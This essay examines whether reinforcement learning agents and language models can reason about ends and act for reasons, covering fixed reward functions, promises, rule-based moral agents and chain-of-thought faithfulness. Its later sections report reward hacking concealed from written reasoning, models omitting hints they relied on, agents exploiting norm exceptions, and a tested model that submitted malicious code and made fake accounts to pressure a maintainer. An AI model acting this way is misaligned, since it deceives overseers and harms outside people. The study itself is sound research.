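In his Amherst talk, Sripada argues that this feature of reinforcement learning cannot be removed. He imagines an agent whose reward function assigns more reward to cheese than to grapes.

1. The reward function sets what the agent seeks for its own sake. A designer or biology supplies it in advance, and the agent learns to act in relation to it.
2. An agent that acts knowingly and competently, with accurate values and no errors, cannot choose grapes over cheese. It can end up with grapes only by accident or through ignorance.
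3. Learning cannot change the reward function, because learning uses that function as its standard of success.

Under the Q-learning rule, if an agent wrongly gives grapes a high stored value, eating them without reward lowers that value. The rule adjusts the stored value to fit the reward, but it does not adjust the reward.

In a moral version of the example, doing harm replaces cheese and doing good replaces grapes. Sripada concludes that an agent with such a reward function is not truly responsible for its bad actions, and that if people are reinforcement learning agents, they are not truly morally responsible for what they do either.

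He considers several ways to free the agent. A larger state space would let it plan, deliberate and control its impulses in a world as complicated as ours, but it would still pursue the same rewards. Randomness does not help either. If the agent takes the recommended action nine times in ten and the alternative once, it will sometimes get grapes, but only because it has become less predictable.

A designer could also let the agent choose its own reward function. It might compare one that favours cheese with one that favours grapes, and adopt whichever scores better on a higher-order reward, say for health. Such an agent could switch to grapes, but it could not knowingly and competently choose the less healthy function, so the higher-order reward constrains it just as the original one did.

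A more ambitious repair makes the reward formal, so that the agent gets 10 for doing whatever morality requires and has to work out what that is. It might start with the principle that it may deceive people when this serves its interests. It then asks, as Kant would, whether it could rationally will this principle as a universal law, concludes that it could not, and gives up the principle. Sripada answers that another agent might start with the target "do whatever your selfish interests require". That agent could reach the same conclusion by the same argument but would not be motivated by it.

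That answer is a stronger objection to moral responsibility than to reasoning about ends. The agent with the moral target was lucky in its starting point, and perhaps deserves no credit for that. But it could still replace many of its particular aims by thinking about them, which is more than Hume's picture seems to allow. A Humean would have to say that the agent had only been finding means to one very abstract end.

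The last repair is to suppose that agents with different reward functions might arrive at the same aims given enough experience, just as people with different initial beliefs can come to agree given enough evidence. Suppose two people start with odds of 1 to 9 and 9 to 1 that a claim is true, and each sees ten independent pieces of evidence, all three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes's rule multiplies both odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, giving 6,561 to 1 and 531,441 to 1. Both people are now almost certain that the claim is true, and their starting odds hardly matter.

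Sripada thinks this comparison matches the wrong parts. A Bayesian changes her degrees of belief, which correspond to the agent's values and policy. The reward function corresponds to her standard of accuracy. One such standard is the Brier score, the squared gap between a degree of belief and the truth, where lower is better. Someone who was 80% confident of rain scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains, and someone who was 30% confident scores 0.49. Evidence about rain changes the forecast but not the scoring rule.

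### Acquired ends

People come to want new things for their own sake all the time, but Sripada's simple agent never does. He explains how people do this through a process he calls reward attachment. For example, a child enjoys being with his father and friends and watching athletes perform. He has these experiences around the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and becomes attached to the team, which then becomes a source of reward signals itself. As a first account of how attachment happens, Sripada suggests latent variable learning, in which a learner infers something unobserved that explains its observations.

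Sripada's claim that the reward function is fixed means that a person starts with a fixed basis for forming attachments. The Lions are a new end for the fan, not just a more exact description of "time with Dad". But he did not reason his way to this end, and what he could become attached to depended on the basis he started with.

Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, reviews experiments on how ends of this kind arise. In a 2005 study by Parkinson and colleagues, rats saw a signal before they received sugar water. The researchers then gave them the sugar water together with a chemical that made them sick. When the rats were later given a lever that produced the signal but no sugar water, they pressed it. They had not learned to press this lever for sugar water, so habit does not easily explain the result. Rigoli concludes that the signal had become valuable in itself.

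People may also adopt ends from one another. In a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek, children aged three to five did a task in which each correct answer earned a plastic disc. The discs made no difference to their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to get them. After that, discs improved their performance. Rigoli regards this and similar studies as the best evidence so far that people adopt ends just by seeing others pursue them. But the children may have wanted the discs only as a means to being like their peers.

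This evidence counts against a simple reading of Sripada's third step. If "reward function" means the list of outcomes a person treats as good in themselves when she plans, learning changes it. The evidence does not count against the version about a fixed basis, because Rigoli thinks acquired ends develop from innate ones or from other people's ends. Acquired ends may also need continued reinforcement, since a signal that keeps appearing without any innate reward gradually stops motivating an animal, though it may not lose its value permanently. None of these changes requires reasoning, since rats undergo some of them.

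Reasoning plays a larger part in revising ends if, as de Font-Reaulx proposes, reward signals are only evidence of a hidden basic value. Ana could then decide that a pleasant feeling had misled her and lower her estimate of the value of what caused it. The comparison with Bayesian learning would also be closer, because she would have beliefs about value that evidence could correct, whatever they were at first. This goes beyond specifying an end, since she may give up something she had valued for its own sake. But her mind would still be optimising for the same hidden value, and a mind that optimised for a different one could reach different conclusions from the same experiences.

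### Alexander's choice

Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, proposes how a process closer to reasoning could produce new ends. He distinguishes basic values, such as food, social bonding and the avoidance of pain, from ultimate values, such as conquest or devotion to God, which guide a person in every situation. In his account, basic values are largely innate. The brain infers which general rule or goal would best secure them across the situations it expects to meet, and begins to pursue that goal for its own sake.

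Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great choosing a life of conquest, philosophy or luxury. The table gives the chance that each life brings a basic reward in each of three places, using figures Rigoli made up for illustration. The averages assume that Alexander spends equal time in each place.

| Ultimate value | Battlefield | Palace | Public square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
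| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

If no option is favored at the start, the model selects conquest. Alexander then pursues conquest even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. Rigoli thinks that people follow ultimate values because this makes choosing easier. Someone whose rule is not to lie does not have to work out whether each lie would benefit them. People may even keep following a rule after it stops being useful, since they sometimes die for their values.

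In the model, a different life would have led Alexander to a different value. If he expected to spend 90% of his time in the palace and to divide the rest equally, luxury would average about 0.57 and conquest 0.45. Rigoli uses this dependence on circumstances to explain why values vary so much between societies and why they change faster in modern ones.

The model also plausibly explains how Ana came to value keeping promises. Doing so may have brought her approval, help and company at home, at school and at work, until she cared about it in itself. She can now keep a promise on a Saturday even when breaking it would benefit her more, and she need not be doing it for any reward she expects. Her change of mind about money fits the model too. Rigoli suggests that in affluent societies, where most people's economic needs are met, getting richer may serve basic values less well than more "spiritual"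 pursuits would. If Ana came to see this, she could stop valuing money for its own sake.

This would revise an end, not only specify it, because conquest is not a more exact description of admiration, nor is friendship of company. But the inference behind it is about means. It is an inference about what will bring the most basic reward, and its conclusion then becomes an end. Hume could accept all of this. Rigoli also supposes that the inference is unconscious, so Ana could not give it as her reason. The finding that rats worked for a signal supports the claim that means can become ends, but it is not evidence that the brain compares whole ways of life, which remains a theoretical proposal.

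### How fixed is the root?

Each of these accounts lets a person acquire or give up ends, but each leaves a root that the process does not change. Sripada stipulates that his agent's reward function is fixed, but it is less certain that human beings have a fixed root of this kind. Psychologists do not agree on what the innate values are, and Rigoli is unsure whether curiosity is one of them. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, discuss theories in which animals compare their current internal states with desired ones, which would make those desired states the root. Rigoli notes that repeated drug use can greatly alter how much someone values the drug, and that chronic pain also brings lasting changes, though he thinks experience is unlikely to erase an innate value altogether. Changes caused by drugs or illness are not revisions by reasoning, however, so they do not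 give Ana the kind of control that Sripada says is missing.

If people have fixed basic values, these seem to constrain them only loosely. Rigoli's other examples of ultimate values are those of Socrates and of Anthony of Egypt, a hermit who lived in the desert to be closer to God. On Rigoli's theory, both men started with much the same basic values as Alexander. A need for esteem and company leaves open nearly every disputed question about how to live, whereas a reward function that favours cheese over grapes settles every choice between the two.

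Richardson's account suggests that Ana may have no basic end from which the others derive. She might revise each of her ends in light of the others, as people sometimes revise their beliefs, with none permanently exempt. Sripada could answer that she must then have a higher-order reward for making her ends fit together. He may be right, but if any standard by which a person changes her mind counts as a reward, then everyone who reasons has a fixed reward function, and evidence about dopamine or learning is irrelevant to whether they do.

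His reply to the Bayesian comparison raises a similar difficulty. A Bayesian cannot revise her standard of accuracy by updating on evidence, yet nobody concludes that she cannot reason about what to believe. Reasoning is therefore compatible with a fixed standard, and may even require one. The reward function is more troubling because it could have been anything. Accuracy seems to be the right standard for beliefs, and someone whose beliefs aimed at something else would be making a mistake. An agent built to pursue its selfish interests makes no mistake by its own standard. Whether it makes one by another standard depends on whether moral requirements give it reasons that do not come from its rewards.

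## Normative reasons and justification

If an agent's reasons all came from its rewards, the best justification it could give for an action would be that the action earned the most reward. Suppose Ana's manager asks her to work a shift, and she lets a program trained by reinforcement learning reply. The program declines. When the manager asks why, he learns from its records that declining had the highest estimated value. He now has an explanation of the decision, but he still doesn't know whether it was a good one. If the designer had chosen different rewards and the program had accepted, he would have received the same kind of explanation, that accepting had the highest estimated value.

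Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, call "it maximized the reward" an uninformative justification. They note that people often give justifications that are little more informative, and others accept them. If someone serves a vegan lunch and says she thought it was the right thing to do, her guests will probably accept that, though they might not accept the same answer from a machine.

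Both answers give a verdict without the reasons that support it. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and on the way you see a child drowning. Overall, you ought to save the child because the danger to the child outweighs your promise, though the promise still helps explain why you should apologise to your friend. Justifying the verdict means citing considerations like these. Explaining why the danger is a reason at all is a separate task. A utilitarian would point to the bad consequences of letting the child die, and a Kantian to the child's dignity, but they can agree that the danger justifies missing dinner.

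The program could do better by listing the rewards that went into its total, for instance 10 for the pay and −4 for the broken promise. The manager would then know that the promise made a difference, but not why breaking it should count as −4 or why it should count at all.

### Where "right", "good" and "reason" could apply

Knoks and Slavkovik sort normative terms into four main categories and ask which parts of a reinforcement learning system each could describe.

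| Category | Example | What it could describe |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic | Ana is required to help | Actions and policies |
| Evaluative | Helping is better than working | Actions, policies and rewards |
| Fittingness | Helping is an appropriate response to her promise | Actions and policies |
| Reasons | Her promise counts in favour of helping | Rewards, with difficulty |

Deontic terms classify an action as either right or wrong, whereas evaluative terms come in degrees and leave room for actions that are neither good nor bad. Fittingness concerns whether a response gets things right. Giving to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is fitting, but giving because most doctors have brown eyes is not.

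Knoks and Slavkovik first treat the reward function as the agent's self-interest. An action is good for the agent if its reward is positive. It is right if the best policy includes it, so a tedious training day with a negative reward can still be the right choice. To represent morality, a designer would add a second reward function and apply "good" and "right" to it in the same way.

Normative reasons are the hardest part of practical reasoning to match to anything in a reinforcement learning agent. A reward is one number for each step, but there are usually several reasons for and against an action. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and it is doubtful that one can always add them up.

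This account of fittingness seems too generous. On this account, an action is a fitting response if it belongs to the best policy, but a policy specifies only what agents do, not why they do it. The two donors do the same thing for different reasons, and Ana might likewise help either because of her promise or because of the van.

### Three attempts to reward morality

Knoks and Slavkovik use these categories to judge three proposals for moral agents. In 2016, David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman described an agent that does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is. The agent can ask a companion which is ethical before it acts. Assume that the two possibilities are equally likely, that a wrong guess earns nothing, and that asking carries no penalty. The expected reward is then 0.5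 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once and 2 for asking first, so the agent asks.

Because the example has a "true" ethical reward function, it makes sense to call the agent's behaviour moral or immoral. But the example also implies that killing three people is right whenever the function rewards it. Knoks and Slavkovik add that the agent asks because asking yields the most reward, so it learns a moral policy only incidentally.

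In the second proposal, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues train a Pac-Man player not to eat ghosts, although the game awards 200 points for eating a frightened one. One policy maximises the score, another imitates demonstrations by players who avoid ghosts, and a third component switches between the two. The rewards behind the imitating policy mix the value of winning with the intended moral penalty. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the system has no separate moral standard, so there is no principled basis for calling its behaviour moral.

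They prefer the third approach, by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values. The agent satisfies the highest value as far as it can, then the next. This leaves room for different kinds of moral consideration, but one of the ranked values is the agent's own achievement, which may come above some moral values. The ranking is also the same in every situation, whereas most philosophers think the importance of a promise depends on the circumstances.

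The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes several ways in which circumstances can change the weight of a reason. A promise made under coercion may be no reason at all. Someone's need for help may be a stronger reason if nobody else is around, and a weaker one if the person is to blame for the trouble. Similarly, her friend's failure to find another helper could strengthen Ana's reason to help without being a separate reason. A single reward function can allow for such changes if the state includes the relevant facts, but a fixed ranking of values cannot.

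### Outbidding a promise

Suppose the shift is worth 10 to Ana, helping is worth 7, and breaking her promise incurs a penalty of 4. Accepting the shift is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so she keeps her promise. If her manager raises the pay until the shift is worth 12, accepting is worth 8 and she breaks it. The promise's only effect is that the shift must be worth more than 11, rather than more than 7, for her to accept it.

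Many people would say that Ana had misunderstood what a promise is if she thought slightly better pay could release her from hers. Raz explained this with "exclusionary reasons", which are reasons not to act for certain other reasons. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer 2023) sets out Raz's view that a promise usually adds an ordinary reason to do what one promised and also excludes some of the reasons for doing something else. If you have promised to meet someone for lunch, you should not cancel because you are a bit tired or because your neighbour is serving a nice brunch.

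The excluded reasons are still reasons. Heuer describes a parent who promises to choose a school purely in the child's interests, and the best school turns out to be expensive and far away. The parent should choose it anyway, but the fees and the commute are still burdens. The parent may think about them as long as they do not determine the choice. Similarly, Ana can regret the lost pay without having been wrong to lose it.

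A promise to meet someone for lunch does not exclude every competing reason. If an elderly relative urgently needs help, that may be a good reason to miss the lunch. But even a trivial promise can exclude a competing brunch, so its power to exclude does not come from being especially weighty. The main difference between a promise and a penalty is that a penalty can prevail only by being large enough.

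The idea implies that people should sometimes act against the balance of their reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers see this as a defect. According to *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, Noam Gur accepts that there can be reasons about reasons but denies that it is reasonable to exclude valid reasons completely. If the shift paid enough to clear all of Ana's debts, it would be hard to insist that the money must not influence her at all.

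Daniel Whiting argues that nobody can act for one reason because of a further reason. In his example, Kelly deserves credit for going to the pub because she promised Dave she would. But if she acts on her promise only because somebody will reward her for creditworthy behaviour, she seems to deserve none. Acting for a good reason is enough to earn credit, so Whiting concludes that Kelly cannot be acting on her promise for a further reason in the second case. Sekine (2026), in *In Defence of Second-Order Reasons*, replies that people choose actions together with the reasons for them. Kant's shopkeeper can charge a fair price because it is fair, or charge the same price to protect his reputation. On Sekine's view these are two different options, and a person can have reasons to choose one over the other.

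Sekine's reply suggests that exclusionary reasons are coherent, but it does not show that promises create them. If Gur is right, a promise may be closer to a very weighty reason, and representing it as a penalty would then be less inaccurate.

### Reproducing the behaviour

A defender of the reinforcement learning view could raise the penalty for breaking the promise to 100. Ana would then keep it unless the shift were worth more than 107. But suppose her aunt falls ill on Saturday, and looking after her is worth 50. Going to her aunt would come to 50 − 100 = −50, so Ana would carry boxes instead. With the old penalty of 4, she would go to her aunt, but she would also take a shift worth 50. No single penalty makes her refuse the shift and go to her aunt when the two are worth the same, because whether an alternative outweighs the penalty depends on how much it is worth, not on what kind of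 reason favours it.

The designer can fix this by adding detail to the state. The penalty for breaking the promise could then be 100 if the alternative is paid work and 4 if it is a family emergency. Alternatively, a constraint could remove "accept" from the available actions whenever a promise is in force. A designer who already knows what Ana should do in every state can always reward that action with 1 and every other action with 0, and an agent that maximises this reward will do everything she should.

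An agent can also exploit exceptions to a constraint. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent complies with a norm but defeats its purpose. In one version of Pac-Man, the player may not eat ghosts, except an orange one next to it, in self-defence. Eating ghosts still earns points, so the player has an incentive to seek out orange ghosts. Similarly, if Ana's promise stops binding her once her friend releases her, she could complain about her back until the friend tells her not to come.

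Alcaraz's basic remedy gives the agent three aims, in order of priority: to avoid violating norms, to avoid exploiting exceptions it brought about itself, and to pursue reward. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some alternative would have. Under this rule, Ana could accept the shift if her friend independently found another helper, but not if she had tried to get herself released.

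So reward functions and constraints can reproduce the behaviour of someone who takes promises seriously. But to write the rewards, the designer must first know which reasons a promise excludes and what its exceptions are for. That thinking takes place outside the agent's calculation, as it did when the friend released Ana from her promise.

Matching behaviour also leaves out part of what Raz's theory requires. Suppose Ana misses the move to look after her aunt, who always pays her for coming. If she goes because her aunt is ill, she acts on a reason that the promise did not exclude, but if she goes for the money, she acts on one that it did. The reward could distinguish the two cases only if it depended on her reason for going as well as on what she did.

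### Reasons as rules with priorities

Some researchers have therefore built reasons into the agent separately from its rewards. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that has to deliver a package across a river as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall off the narrow bridge. If the agent moves onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the agent pulls them out.

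The agent's moral knowledge consists of default rules, which the philosopher John Horty uses to model reasons. A default rule links a fact to an action that the fact favours, and it applies unless something defeats it. Here one rule links a person on the bridge to waiting, and another links a person in the water to a rescue. The agent may also have learned that rescue takes priority. At each step it works as follows:

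1. It checks which morally relevant facts hold in the current state.
2. It finds the rules that these facts trigger.
3. It checks whether any next move is compatible with all of them. If a person on the bridge blocks the way to someone who is drowning, no move is, because a rescue requires stepping onto the bridge and waiting forbids it.
4. If the rules conflict, it follows the one with priority. If it has learned no priority, it chooses between them at random.
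5. It removes every move that does not fit the chosen rule. The ordinary reinforcement learning policy then selects from what is left.

Suppose the agent has not yet learned the priority and happens to choose to wait. It rules out moving onto the bridge, and the person in the water drowns. A "moral judge", who may be a human or another program, then tells the agent that it should have carried out a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent adds this rule if it does not already have it and ranks it above the rule it followed, so next time it will attempt the rescue.

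The judge identifies the relevant fact after one mistake. An agent given only a score of −100 would know that something had gone wrong, but it would need many such scores to work out whether the problem was the drowning person, the person on the bridge or the late package.

The filter also does much of what Raz wanted. For Ana, a rule to keep promises would remove "accept" before she compared any values, so she would turn down the shift whether it was worth 12 or 1,200. A second, higher-priority rule about sick relatives would still let her go to her aunt.

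Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first working version. This version treats the duty not to push people off the bridge as a constraint on the agent's moves, and rescue as a task that a neural network learns. In her initial tests, in which a program acted as the judge, the agent learned its reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations it inferred.

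The design shares a weakness with Rodriguez-Soto's ranking of values. Once the agent has ranked rescue above waiting, it does so in every case, even if the swimmer is almost certainly beyond help and the person on the bridge would drown too. A designer can add rules for such cases, but the current rules don't depend on probabilities.

The agent's justifications also depend on its teacher. Baum and colleagues distinguish actions supported by the agent's own reasons from actions supported by the actual reasons. If a judge taught the agent that punctual delivery outranks rescue, the agent could cite a rule for letting someone drown, but only its own reasons would support the action. People can see exactly what to object to in a citable rule, which they cannot do with a learned value, but such a rule does not guarantee that the agent's reasons are good.

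### GRACE

A later design by some of the same researchers extends the approach to other kinds of AI agent, including language models. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue that most current systems combine two different questions, what would achieve the agent's goal and what it ought to do, in a single policy. As a result, people cannot inspect or challenge the moral part separately.

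GRACE splits the decision among three modules. A Moral Module uses default rules to determine which types of action, such as "protect this information", are permissible. A Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, picks a specific action that serves its goal within those limits. A Guard then checks the action and blocks it if it falls outside them. An outside Moral Advisor corrects the rules by saying what the system should have done and why.

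Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow patients' explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the assistant follows the Moral Module's privacy rule and does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module then adds a rule to report foreseeable harm, which outranks the privacy rule.

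Later the patient sends the same message and asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule favours reporting the risk, the rule about wishes favours not intervening, and neither has priority. The Moral Module therefore permits both. The Decision-Making Module has to choose, perhaps by estimating how great the danger is and whether an intervention would work. If it decides to phone for help, the Guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

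This is better than the bridge agent's random choice, and it lets the system take probabilities into account. But it leaves the hardest moral question to the module that pursues the system's goal, and that module does not have to state its reasons. An assistant whose goal was to keep patients using the service might stay silent for that reason, and the Moral Module would have approved its silence. The advisor could object and add a priority only after the patient had come to harm.

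### A reason or a filter?

If Ana's sister takes her phone and deletes every offer of work that clashes with a promise, Ana will never take a shift when she should be helping a friend. But her sister, not Ana, is turning the shifts down for a reason. The learned policy in the bridge agent seems to be in Ana's position. It was trained to deliver packages, and the filter removes the moves that would leave someone to drown.

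One answer is that this objection draws the boundary of the agent in the wrong place. The rules and the filter are parts of the system, and the system as a whole stops for drowning people because they are drowning. One part of Ana's brain restrains another, and nobody concludes from this that she doesn't act for reasons. Jahn and colleagues avoid the question by treating such systems only as if they were moral agents.

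What the system can do with its reasons matters more than the boundary. Someone who rescues swimmers because their lives are in danger will also see a reason to help a man trapped in a burning hut. The bridge agent has a rule about people in the water, but it hasn't learned that drowning is a reason to act because it endangers life. Without a rule about fires, it will deliver its package and keep ignoring fires until a judge complains.

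That is a limitation of these rules, and a more general rule about danger to life would cover the hut. But the agent would then need to recognise danger in unlabelled situations, which takes the kind of perception that McDowell thought rules could not replace. People have similar gaps. A child who learns that hitting is wrong may have to be told separately about biting, but she usually needs fewer corrections as she gets older because she comes to understand what the rules have in common. A system that extended its rules in this way, without needing a complaint about each new case, would have a much better claim to respond to reasons.

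### Giving and asking for reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom looks for the difference outside the individual agent. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (Sarkar, 2018) presents Brandom's example of a parrot that squawks "that's red" whenever it sees something red. A person may make the same sound in the same circumstances, but in Brandom's view only the person's remark is a move in a social practice he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons.

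Players in this game keep score of what each of them is committed and entitled to. Making a claim commits a person to its consequences. In Sarkar's example, someone who signs a job offer is committed to turning up at nine. If the employee also claims a travel allowance, the manager can challenge the claim, and the employee has to defend it or give it up.

When Ana tells her friend "I'll be there on Saturday", she commits herself to keeping the day free, and her friend can hold her to it. If her manager objects that she agreed to be available at weekends, Ana can answer that she made the promise first, or that the agreement covered only Sundays. The manager may accept or dispute this, and either of them may have to back down.

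A lone reward maximiser does not take part in a practice of making commitments and answering challenges. It can respond to promises as reliably as a parrot responds to red things, and it can predict that breaking one will lead to a quarrel, but predicting a quarrel is different from being committed to keeping the promise. If Ana stays at home on Saturday despite her promise to a friend, and the friend is too polite to complain, the prediction was wrong but she has still broken her word. A penalty also differs from a challenge, because a good answer can defeat a challenge, whereas an agent that receives a reward of −4 has no way to reply that it did nothing wrong.

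Sarkar thinks reinforcement learning could in principle move towards Brandom's picture. He proposes that a state paired with an action can play the role of a claim, and that it commits the agent to whichever further pairs can follow from it. This loses the distinction Brandom needs between what can follow from an act and what the act commits someone to. A person who signs a contract may never turn up for work, but signing does not commit them to staying away.

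Brandom's view may make reasoning depend too much on other people. A castaway who reasons about how to store water has nobody to challenge him, yet he can reason well or badly. A follower of Brandom could reply that he learned to reason among other people and now keeps score of himself. That is plausible for a castaway who grew up in society, but it makes social practice seem more like the source of his ability to reason than a part of each use of it. If so, a machine might acquire the same ability in some other way.

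The bridge agent and GRACE take a limited part in Brandom's game. They can cite the rule behind a decision, and they accept criticism that comes with a reason. But the bridge agent cannot ask its judge why rescuing a drowning person takes priority over waiting, or point out that the judge said the opposite last week. Jahn and colleagues leave room for the agent inside GRACE to contest a rule, but the Moral Advisor always makes the final decision. Neither Ana nor her friend has that authority. If the friend says Ana promised to come on Saturday and Ana remembers agreeing to Sunday, one of them has to convince the other.

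## Written reasoning in language models

DQN could give no reason for its moves, and the bridge agent could only cite its rules. If Ana asks a current language model whether to take the shift, it may write several paragraphs about her promise, her rent and her friend before making a recommendation. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It reads like deliberation, and developers use reinforcement learning to train models to write it.

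### How training shapes the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns by predicting the next token in a vast amount of human writing. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, treating writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. The reward often comes only at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

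Butlin's reason for denying agency to models that only predict the next word does not apply to models trained with reinforcement learning. Each token the model writes changes the state in which it chooses the next one, and training reinforces early tokens that lead to reward much later.

Sripada illustrates this kind of reasoning with a riddle. Julia has two sisters and one brother, Martin. How many sisters does Martin have? The answer is three, because Julia is his sister too. Suppose a model tries the riddle four times during training:

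| Attempt | Written reasoning | Answer | Reward | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Julia and her two sisters are all Martin's sisters | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Martin has the same sisters as Julia | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | The riddle mentions two sisters | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Two sisters plus one brother makes three | 3 | 1 | +1 |

The last column comes from a common method called group relative policy optimisation, which compares the attempts with one another. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the method computes

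Correct: (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1

Wrong: (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1

It then makes every token in attempts 1 and 4 more likely and every token in attempts 2 and 3 less likely. If all four answers had been correct, every score would have equaled the average and the model would have learned nothing.

Attempt 4 gets the right answer by adding a brother to two sisters, which makes no sense, but it earns as much credit as attempt 1 because the credit goes to the whole text, whatever reasons it states. Training on many riddles should eliminate this particular mistake, since with two brothers the same method would give four, which is wrong. But training puts no such pressure on a stated reason that doesn't affect the answer, so a model could keep giving that reason as long as its answers were right.

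The method also does not estimate action values. During training, it uses the group's average instead, and the trained model picks each token according to its probability. A language model that deliberated well would therefore be poor evidence for valuationism.

### Does the text lead to the answer?

A model might write two paragraphs about trust and then advise Ana to keep her promise. If the paragraphs are deliberation, the model gives this advice because of what it wrote. If they are a by-product, it would have given the same advice without them. They could also be a rationalisation, in which case something else, such as the way Ana phrased the question, determined the advice, and the model then wrote an argument for it.

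*CASE* (2026) describes two causal paths from the question to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one direct. Both can operate at once, so researchers have to intervene to find out how much each contributes.

In one kind of experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study found that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. This is good evidence that written reasoning leaves out some of what influenced the answer, but the reasons it does include may still have influenced the answer too. Similarly, if Ana says she is helping because she promised, and does not mention the van, her promise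 may still be one of her reasons.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this more directly by inserting errors into a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. In Sripada's riddle, the inserted error might be the claim that there are four girls. A model that then answers "four" is relying on the text, while one that answers "three" without comment has probably reached its answer some other way. The study finds that the role of the text depends on the difficulty of the task. That makes sense, since most people can add 12 and 9 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

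*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task well. It also cites a 2026 study in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

Even text that a model needs may not mean what it appears to mean. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions a proposal that a chain of thought is best seen as an "externalized computational state", a place to store intermediate results, rather than as a message to a reader. Someone who ties a knot in her handkerchief to remember a promise needs the knot, but it does not state her reason for keeping the promise. A model's words could work partly like this, even though they also form readable sentences.

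*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the internal concepts behind a model's written reasoning with those behind its answer when it responds directly, across five language models and four datasets. The two sets mostly matched, but a match did not show how much a concept contributed to the answer, and some concepts that did contribute never appeared in the text. Some models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

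*Position* (2026) describes a further test, in which researchers change the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether the model's behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. If the model advises Ana to decline the shift because of her promise, researchers can remove the promise from the question and ask again. The model passes if it now recommends taking the shift. This resembles imagining a past in which Ana's friend had released her, and it has a similar limit. Passing shows that the promise affected the advice, but it could have done so directly, without the two paragraphs about trust having any effect.

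How far a model acts on its stated reasons depends partly on how its developers trained it. *CASE* reports a training method that strengthens the path through the written reasoning and weakens the direct path from question to answer. In tests of three language models on four datasets, the method improved measures of faithfulness by an average of more than 37% over the best alternatives, with competitive accuracy.

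### Penalising what a model writes

Training can also weaken that connection. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that passes its tests but does not work. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

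*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This was a small run and not part of any released model, but the comparison makes it likely that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

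If Ana's sister scolds her every time she mentions money, Ana may stop mentioning money but still take just as many shifts, because the easiest way to avoid a penalty for stating a reason is to stop stating it.

The starting figure also means that the model originally mentioned almost 89% of its shortcuts, a far higher rate than models show for hints. This may be because a model can follow a hint without planning, whereas a shortcut through a programming task often takes several steps to work out, so writing out the reasoning helps the model more. Researchers would have to compare hints and shortcuts in the same model to be sure.

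### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

Written reasoning also lets researchers compare what a model does with what it judges to be right. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model affected real people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that this caused no real-world harm.

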